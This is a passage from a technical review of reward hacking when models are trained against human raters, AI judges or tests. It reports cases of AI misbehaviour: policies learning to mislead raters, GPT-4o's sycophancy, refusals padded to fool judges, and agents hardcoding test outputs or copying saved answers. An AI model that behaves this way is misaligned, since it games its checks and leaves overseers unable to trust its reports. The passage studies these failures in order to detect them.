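Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many comparisons. With 100 comparisons, developers would miss a true win rate of 55% about five times in six. Some published checks are even smaller. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, reports one author's ratings of outputs for 30 prompts. A model would have to win 21 of 30 comparisons for the result to be distinguishable from chance.

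A flat human curve from a small batch is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, because the batch may have been too small to detect a real gain. It is more useful to test whether the human win rate falls short of the judge's. Judge verdicts are easy to collect, so developers can estimate the judge's rate almost exactly, but distinguishing a human rate of 52.5% from a judge's rate of 57.5% still takes nearly 800 human comparisons.

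Comparing against a fixed reference makes slow drift easier to detect. Suppose a policy gets slightly worse each round, winning 49% of comparisons with its predecessor. Detecting that decline in a single round would take almost 20,000 comparisons. If preferences are consistent, so that the log-odds add up across rounds, then after five rounds the policy would win only about 45% of comparisons with the starting model, and 780 comparisons would usually be enough to detect that.

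Disagreement among raters increases the number of comparisons needed. If raters pick the wrong response at random a quarter of the time, a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%, and the number needed rises from 190 to 780. Taking the majority vote of three raters on each pair would reduce the number of pairs to about 410 but require more than 1,200 ratings. For estimating an average, single ratings on many fresh prompts are usually a better use of money.

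But noise can also hide an improvement completely. Nie and colleagues tested reward models before and after training on human preferences. One type of model's accuracy stayed between 59% and 60% on pairs labeled by one randomly chosen rater, but rose from 67% to 71% on pairs where three raters agreed. The pairs with agreement are probably easier too, so the two sets don't measure quite the same thing.

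Extra ratings of the same pair add less information than ratings of new pairs, because they share whatever is unusual about that pair. Chen and Pan's 300 ratings covered 100 pairs, so their margin of error was about 9 percentage points instead of the roughly 6 that 300 independent ratings would have given. Some ratings may not reflect any stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale, and suggests showing raters the same item twice to find items they can't rate consistently.

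### Testing many checkpoints and choosing among them

Testing every checkpoint separately also raises the risk of false alarms. If developers run ten independent tests at the 5% level, they have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Tightening each test to 0.5% lowers that chance to about 5%, but detecting a 55% win rate then takes about 1,330 comparisons per checkpoint instead of 780. A single test for a trend across all checkpoints needs fewer ratings, since every rating contributes to it.

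Developers also like to keep the checkpoint that people rate highest. Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the reference, and each gets 100 comparisons. The highest win rate among them will average nearly 58%, purely by luck. Repeating this selection over many rounds causes a more serious problem. It favors whatever the raters wrongly like, so it becomes training on the ratings, which are then no longer a held-out check.

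Human labels also stop being an independent check once developers tune a judge to match them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels on 80% of a small subset, but the same prompt matched only 51.9% on the full test suite. Keeping a separate batch of ratings out of every decision until the end of training avoids both problems.

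### When training misleads the raters

These calculations assume that human error is random. If training makes the policy better at fooling raters, more ratings will make the estimate more precise but won't remove its bias.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this on two tasks with known answers. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. They trained 7-billion-parameter models against automatic rewards meant to resemble human approval. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The judges had three minutes per question or ten per program and earned more for correct verdicts.

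| Task | Change in human approval | Raters' error rate | Raters' false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, but on a chart of human ratings alone, all three runs would have looked like progress. The raters put in at least as much effort after training as before. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The programming reward had required a program to pass only the two simplest tests. After training, the incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass the few simple tests that raters tend to write.

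Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this experiment. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but training cut them to about 480. Chandna and colleagues estimate that this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward only arguments that sounded good. When the team reran the experiment with the general reward model, a newer base model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the exploitation disappeared.

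The critics blame the exploitation entirely on the missing text, but another of their runs doesn't fit that explanation. When they restored the truncation and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the exploitation didn't return. The change of base model or prompting must matter too. They also didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in practice, and that real raters with limited time can't check a long source either.

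The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but not the finding that people approved more of these models' wrong answers. A policy seems most likely to learn to mislead when the judge can't check an answer against its source, and human ratings then fail too if the raters can't check it either. These raters had three minutes, while most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage.

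### The GPT-4o release

User satisfaction can also be misleading evidence, as a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, showed. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic update came to be released. Among other changes, the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated evaluations generally looked good, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users'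 response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user test was not a true held-out check, because thumbs ratings were part of the training reward and also among the measures OpenAI uses to compare models in user tests. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, both the reward and the test measure go up. In its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The expert testers' judgments were not tied to the training signal in this way, and the testers could comment on things no metric covered. OpenAI has since said it will block releases over such qualitative concerns, even when user tests look good.

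An experiment from November 2026 suggests that newer models haven't changed what users like. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy questions or revise emails with it. When told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the model scored 82% on a factual test in which a simulated user kept pushing back, compared with 60% without special instructions. People rated the more accurate version as less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. However, the factual test was separate from the conversations they rated, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers and may have disliked being contradicted.

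### Which raters, with what time and tools

Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor check on any self-training loop that might learn to please raters. Raters need a specific question, such as whether an answer is correct, and a realistic chance of answering it correctly. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online participants used web searches to check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If five such raters made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, so much of the error must be shared.

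An AI fact-checker with a search engine was 87.7% accurate, better than the crowd, which is one reason to consider using AI panels instead of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the raters the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised it to 91.3%, though this stopped helping as they gained experience. When raters also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much, and raters who defer to one AI add little independent evidence when checking another AI's judgments.

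Feedback helps people learn when to distrust an answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when an AI assistant talked with people who got no feedback, it persuaded them of false answers 48% of the time. Other participants got unhelpful hints along with feedback, and their reliance on those hints fell from 29% to 4% over the practice trials. Raters could get similar practice on examples with known answers before each batch. Trick items help screen out careless raters. Chen and Pan included pairs where one image belonged to an unrelated prompt, and they dropped one of their four raters for missing too many.

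Careful rating at this level is too slow for every checkpoint. Wang and colleagues, who trained policies against deliberately biased judges, considered continuous human rating infeasible, so they used human ratings to check their unbiased automatic judge instead. Two of the authors rated responses from 24 evaluation steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small compared with the 0.5 bonus the team had added. But an average of absolute differences can't show whether the judge's scoring became more lenient during training, which is the error that matters most here.

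A limited budget is probably best spent on large batches of answers from the starting model, the final model and one or two checkpoints in between, especially where the judge's score rises fastest. Raters should have the source material and enough time to use it, and a few experts should be free to report anything that seems wrong. Each batch should also include the current policy's answers to questions with known solutions, without telling raters which ones they are. Exact-answer audits such as *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) use answer keys to measure how often an AI judge accepts wrong answers, and the same method works for people. If raters accept more of the policy's wrong answers at each checkpoint, the trend in their ratings is no more trustworthy than the trend in the judge's scores.

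## Can stronger AI judges or hidden tests replace human raters?

Careful human rating costs too much to repeat at every checkpoint. Two cheaper checks are a stronger AI judge that isn't used in training and, for tasks such as programming, tests hidden from the policy. An AI judge can grade thousands of responses per checkpoint, which removes most of the sampling noise that would take many expensive human ratings to reduce. But grading more responses doesn't remove errors that the AI judge shares with the training judge. Hidden tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

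### Auditing with a panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as mentioning a particular symptom. A training judge decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the judge marked as met. In each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

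Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the policy's responses to 300 test questions. The panel and the training judge scored the same responses with the same rubrics, so any difference between their scores came from the judges.

The exploitation rate looks only at criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint. It is the weighted share of these that all three panel judges reject:

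$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,N_c\,R_c}{\sum_c w_c\,N_c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$, $N_c$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $R_c$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the training judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. The panel accepts the first, unanimously rejects the second, and splits two to one against the third. A split vote doesn't count as a rejection, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

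| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training (medicine, science) | 82.9%, 75.8% | 92.1%, 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score at start | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.319 (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

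In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the same run lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200. The run therefore combined real improvement with later exploitation, and stopping around step 200 would have kept most of the benefit. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar rise in the exploitation rate with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, but they trained only one model per setting.

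The exploitation rate needs some care, because it can also rise when training merely stalls. Take 100 equally weighted criteria that the judge did not credit last time, and suppose it wrongly accepts 10% of unmet criteria at random. If training makes the policy meet 20 of the 100, the judge credits those and about 8 of the other 80, for a rate of 29%. If later training adds only 5 met criteria, the judge credits those and about 9.5 others, and the rate jumps to 66%. Nobody has exploited anything, and there are just fewer real gains to dilute the errors. Random errors wouldn't keep pushing the training judge's score up while the panel's score fell, however, so the two score curves are needed to interpret the rate. (Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a signal from the policy's own probabilities that peaked at about the same time as the panel's score.)

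The 53,447 false credits had three main causes, each accounting for about a third: the training judge gave full credit for a partly met criterion, credited something the response only implied, or accepted a response for being on roughly the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type hardly differed between judges or during training. A developer could therefore look for these types of error before training starts, but wouldn't know how many training will produce.

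### When the rubric is wrong

A stronger judge still has to apply the same rubric. To test the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the starting medical model with the strong-judge run's final model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the final model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't.

Verifier error occurs when a judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. Rubric error occurs when the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric rewards the wrong thing. A panel that grades with the training rubric can detect only verifier error.

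The rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and less than 9% to avoiding something, such as a false claim. Over training, the model went from meeting 28% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 43%, but slipped from 52% to 50% on the avoidance criteria. Its responses nearly tripled in length. The imbalance in the rubrics is a plausible cause, but nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric to confirm it.

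HealthBench didn't reveal the problem because its rubrics also mostly reward responses for what they include. The strong-judge run's HealthBench score rose by almost half, but when the panel rated responses to HealthBench questions without the rubric, it gave the trained model 4.4 out of 7 overall and the starting model 4.6. An outside benchmark can have the same flaw as the training reward if it measures quality in the same way.

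It is also uncertain whether the panel was right without the rubric. On the original medical questions, it rated the trained model 1.1 points higher for completeness, 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness. But its instructions made conciseness one of five scored qualities, and the correctness scale counted false claims, so an answer three times as long would lose points even if the same share of its claims were false. Counting errors may well be the right choice for a patient, but the lower correctness score may depend on that choice. No human raters compared these answers.

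### How good is the panel?

Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the judges against pass/fail labels from medical and science experts, with about 3,200 labels per subject. They report macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that weights passes and fails equally.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel judges | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
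| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this measure, the panel is no better than the strong training judge. The low exploitation rate in the strong-judge runs shows only that the judge and the panel agreed, and both could have been wrong. Combining three judges also brought no clear gain over using one. The judges may be making the same mistakes, but noise in the expert labels could also explain this result.

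Mahmoud and colleagues treat the exploitation rate as a lower bound because a credit counts as exploited only if all three judges reject it. That holds only if the panel rarely rejects something an expert would accept. The panel is also less independent than it looks, since both training judges and GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI. A blind spot shared by OpenAI's models would hide a false credit, because one approving vote keeps it out of the exploitation rate. Adding judges helps only if they make different errors, and some errors that models learn in self-play get past whole ensembles.

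The validation also has a gap because the experts labeled responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody had trained against these rubrics. A panel can grade ordinary responses well and still misgrade responses from a model trained to get high scores from a judge.

### Outputs that fool several judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) encountered this failure in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge, trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, first wrote an analysis in the style of the gold judge's reasoning.

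With the judges that scored immediately, the training score rose to near its maximum of 9 while the gold score eventually fell, and a larger judge only delayed the fall. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, and the gold score climbed especially fast after 700 to 1,000 steps. Going by these scores alone, training with the reasoning judges appeared to succeed.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B. The policy was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that made the refusals seem required and correct. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to counter this, but the added text still misled the judge.

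The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. But another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs, learned a similar strategy and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts.

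This probably happened because the training judge had become too much like the gold judge. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold judge's reasoning, the policies' gold scores fell in the usual way. Imitation seems to have given the training judge the gold judge's weaknesses as well as its strengths, so responses that fooled one also fooled the other. GPT-4.1 is a separate model, but it also comes from OpenAI, and the policies built on Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard. The experiment shows that this kind of deception can transfer between judges, but it is still unclear how often it does or whether it works on judges from other companies.

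It also shows that a judge's agreement score is a poor guide to how the judge will work in training. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, using a statistic that equals 100 for perfect agreement. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9. Training with the first judge led to a visible collapse in the gold score, and training with the second led to the hidden one.

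Counting refusals or reading a handful of responses would have exposed the problem. A sudden late jump in an auditor's score, like the one for version 12 of Meta's chatbot, is a good reason to do both.

### Calibration and disagreement

Developers often justify an AI judge by its agreement with human labels, but they can be measuring that agreement on a very small sample. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge that graded the quality of code folders matched 80% of labels on the subset used to tune it, but 51.9% on the full set. The subset had 15 folders, of which the judge matched 12. Even without tuning on those folders, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

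On the full set of 54 folders, the judge matched 28 labels. If it kept its 12 matches from the subset, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Errors in the labels may explain some of that shortfall, because those 39 were labeled by a model calibrated on the human scores, not by people. Four rounds of rewording the rubric did not raise agreement on the full set. Making the judge explain its reasoning before giving a score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%.

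An optimizer can also exploit a judge's preference for certain wording. In another part of the same project, an automatic optimizer rewrote an agent's instructions so that its explanations used terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. The human labels held back for checking a judge should therefore include some for the policy's recent outputs.

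Another idea is to watch for disagreement between two outside judges, since an exploit that fools one might not fool the other. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) examined this using policies about the size of GPT-2 and two judges, a Claude model and an OpenAI model. The judges' average scores moved in opposite directions between successive checkpoints in 14 of 31 cases, but only five of those cases remain after ignoring changes of up to 0.05 points on a ten-point scale.

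The judges' scores rarely moved in opposite directions on individual prompts (75 of 1,920 cases). Such disagreement was about as common during apparent improvement as during apparent exploitation. The judges disagreed in 15 of the 100 cases where the training reward and the main outside judge's score both rose, and in 15 of the 127 cases where the reward rose and that judge's score fell. Checking for disagreement would also miss the deception that Liu and colleagues found, where both judges approved.

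Abahana makes a better case for looking at individual prompts. In 3 of 12 training settings, the reward rose while the main judge's score fell on some individual prompts, but never in the averages. However, each score came from a single call to the judge, so some of those drops must be due to chance. Scoring the same responses again would show how many.

### Hidden tests for code

A developer can check whether code works by running it. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a simple case from KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write faster kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics chip. One task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All the original test inputs were positive, so ReLU left them unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote code that recognized the test and returned the input without computing anything. Hidden tests with negative inputs exposed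 this immediately.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from Weco AI, which builds AI research agents, measured how common such gaps are. Agents repeatedly edited a program, ran a public evaluation and built on the versions that scored well. The model weights didn't change, but choosing versions by their public score optimizes for that score, much as training does.

For 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score measured the speed of the kernel on its own, and the hidden score measured the training speed of a full model that used the kernel. For 10 problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, the public score used a limited set of cases and the hidden score used the full set. The public score improved but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench optimizations.

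The problem got worse with more search. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Most of the real gains seem to have come early.

The 73.8% figure counts both exploitation and real speedups that have little effect on training. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 1% faster, and timing noise can hide that. Other kernels are fast on their own because of tricks, such as turning off the calculation of gradients, that make them useless for training.

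Asking the agent to check its own work for exploitation did not reliably help. In one setting, the model reviewed its history for signs of exploitation whenever the public score improved. The exploitation rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), also from Weco AI, tested agents on building 30 larger programs, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. In one run, an agent wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of visible tests and 43% of hidden ones. Later in the run, it stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up, which passed 97% of visible tests and no hidden ones. The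 search selected the table because its visible score was higher.

Such blatant cheating was rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but an agent that wasn't skilled enough would leave the same gap. They also tested a C compiler that an AI had built under human supervision, without using their visible tests as a target. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, so a gap of 14.5 points can arise without optimizing for the visible tests. As with a lenient judge, growth in the gap is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than its size.

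An AI judge that reads the code can complement hidden tests. In *EvilGenie* (2025), where agents could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into their programs or editing the test files, a language-model judge detected clear-cut cases very well, and hidden tests added little. A judge would be expected to catch cheating that is plain to see in the code, but it is less likely to catch the failure in the database program, where each part looks reasonable and the problem appears only when the parts interact.

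Hidden tests also fail if agents can find the answers. In the project behind *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents with access to files found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite, while the same agent setup passed 68.1% in a clean environment. The copying was discovered because the agents passed a case whose expected answer was mistakenly nonsensical, one that analyzing the contract would not produce. The project now includes such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score is a sign of possible cheating.

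The hidden set must also be large enough. In that project's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimization and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. This close match is weak evidence because the held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could easily shift the result by one.

### A self-improving agent that exploited less

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that exploitation fell as a system improved itself. The system, AIDE², rewrites a research agent's code, including its search strategy, prompts and memory, but does not change the agent's language model.

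AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent works on a task with a fixed budget, sees only a public score, and submits one solution. The system then scores that solution on private data, and the agent's grade is its average private score across all tasks.

In the outer loop, another agent reads the grades of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite, and the system keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. The agent doing the tasks never sees the private score, and the system never chooses between agents by their public scores. An agent that overfits the public score will tend to submit solutions that do badly on private data, so the system will tend to reject it. In the earlier experiments, the public score guided the whole search and nothing penalized overfitting.

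An eight-day run produced 99 proposed rewrites. AIDE² accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues then tested three of the agents on kernel writing, which was not one of the selection tasks. They placed the kernels in training programs for different models and counted how often a public gain failed to carry over. This exploitation rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the final version from step 85. The company's human-built agent scored 39%.

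These percentages come from 38 pairings of a kernel with a training program, so they correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases. The drop from 21 to 12 would be borderline evidence even if the pairings were independent, and those that share a kernel aren't. The final agent's lead over the human-built one is three cases. The results all come from a single lineage, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites made the difference. One simple candidate is the reminder in the final agent's prompts that the model's score will come from private data.

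The separation between the loops was also incomplete. The outer loop picked the best of up to 100 versions by their private grades, so those grades became a proxy reward for the outer loop. And the final agent contained a patch that directly affected private scoring. It stopped a single failed test case on one task from crashing the scoring of all the others. The repair was legitimate, but an agent whose code can affect its own private scoring could also corrupt it.

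Four outside benchmarks that were not used for selection give better evidence of real improvement. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, although the step-47 version did better than the final one on two. A loop that selects on hidden tests also needs a separate set of benchmarks like these that it never uses for selection.

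## What does rising agreement between judge and model mean?

A self-judging loop already records the acceptance rate, which is the share of the policy's answers that the judge marks as correct, so tracking it requires no extra raters, outside panels or hidden tests. When the rate rises, the judge and policy agree more often about what counts as a good answer. The policy may be producing more right answers or more convincing wrong ones, or the judge may have become more lenient. Checking a few hundred answers against known solutions can often distinguish these cases.

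### Splitting the acceptance rate

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $T$ the judge's true-positive rate (the share of right answers it accepts) and $F$ its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). The acceptance rate is then

$$p = a\,T + (1-a)\,F$$

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judge its own answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Before any training, 20.9% of the answers were right. The judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers (the true-positive rate) and 65.1% of the wrong ones (the false-positive rate). Accepted right answers therefore made up 20.1% of all answers and accepted wrong ones 51.5%, for an acceptance rate of 71.6%. About 72% of the accepted answers were wrong.

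Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the judge–truth gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,F - a\,(1-T)$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, so it can never exceed $1-a$. This limit only restates that acceptance can't exceed 100%, but a developer can use it to see how much room there is for exploitation. The gap can reach 79 points for a policy that is right 21% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

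Under the same formula, if the judge's two rates stay fixed, each extra point of accuracy raises acceptance by only $T-F$ points. This difference is the judge's discrimination, which is 0.313 here. For better answers alone to raise acceptance from 0.716 to 0.938, accuracy would have to go from 21% to about 92%. A large jump in acceptance under a judge with low discrimination is therefore suspicious even before anyone checks the answers.

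### A judge that reported 94% when the truth was 20%

The judge's acceptance rate rose to 0.938 in Zhou's experiment. The policy had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which kept accuracy low on problems the model could otherwise solve. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then judged them, seeing the final answer and a short written solution but no answer key. Zhou used DPO to train the policy to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones, then checked the final answers for all 1,319 test questions against the answer key, which never entered a prompt or a reward.

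| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.507 | 0.735 |
| False-positive rate | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Discrimination | 0.313 | 0.059 |

The first three rows after training are averages over three random seeds, whose results differed very little. The last two rows come from the seed with the mildest change. Before training, keeping only the accepted answers would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28%. After training, it would have raised accuracy by only about one point, so the judge's selections provided almost no useful training signal. At a discrimination of 0.059, even a real gain of ten points in accuracy would raise the acceptance rate by only 0.6 points.

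In a control run, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by three points and the judge–truth gap barely changed, which indicates that the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself. Extending training from two rounds to five left acceptance near 0.9 and accuracy still flat.

After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a typical case from a similar experiment, a problem in which three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the solution.

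Wang's experiment used separate, frozen judges and policy-gradient training instead of DPO. It trained two small Qwen2.5 policies against eight judges in twelve pairings. Acceptance rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four points. In the worst case, the share of answers accepted by a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Training on the answer key instead of a judge raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence about the judges.

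Wang also found that accuracy on sampled answers can rise without the model learning to solve many more problems. Accuracy on the training samples rose in eleven of the twelve pairings. In one of them, Wang tested the model on held-out problems after 50 steps. Randomly sampled answers were right 23 points more often than before training, but the model's most likely answer was right only 3.5 points more often, which is within the margin of error. The model had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favored. The same thing happened under the answer-key reward, so it isn't a sign of exploitation either. A held-out check should use the same sampling settings at every checkpoint, and preferably also measure the accuracy of the most likely answer.

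### Where the gap stayed small

With reasoning switched on, the gap after training was much smaller. It was only 0.086 on a variant of GSM8K where the 4B model started at 84% accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model was right 89% of the time, the gap was slightly negative, and Zhou saw no exploitation. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as both policy and judge on GSM8K, showed a weaker effect. It was a strict judge at the start, accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers.

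A poor judge can still have a small gap, though. In the run with reasoning on, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a gap of zero when accuracy is 60%.

Whether exploitation occurred also depended on the random seed. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, using five seeds. In three, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. Outputs also grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly and the false-positive rate did not rise. Accuracy was flat in all five. One run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a training recipe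 is safe. Output length would have been a poor warning sign, because it moved in opposite directions in the Qwen and Gemma runs.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct as its reward, and calibrates that estimate before training. Across 25,600 of the policy's own samples per run, the gap between this reward and actual correctness stayed flat, with the reward slightly too low. A simpler judge built on the same model underestimated correctness by about twice as much, but it didn't start overestimating it either.

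The false-positive rate can also rise when a policy is really improving, because the policy tends to fix its obvious mistakes first, and those that remain are harder to spot. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are wrong. The judge accepts 10% of the 40 glaring errors and 70% of the 20 subtle ones, so it accepts 18 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 30%. If training then corrects 30 of the glaring errors and changes nothing else, the judge accepts 15 of the remaining 30 wrong answers, and the false-positive rate rises to 50%.

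Something similar probably happened in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), also known as RLSR. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own verdicts about integration problems, and its false-positive rate rose slowly while its accuracy on test problems kept improving. Measuring accepted wrong answers as a share of *all* answers, $(1-a)F$, avoids the problem. This share falls from 18% to 15% in the example, but it rose from about 51% to 72% in Zhou's run. Zhou uses its starting value to rank settings by risk before training begins.

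All of these measures need labeled wrong answers, which get scarcer as accuracy rises. At 90% accuracy, 1,000 labeled answers include about 100 wrong ones, so a false-positive rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

### Would a different judge have noticed?

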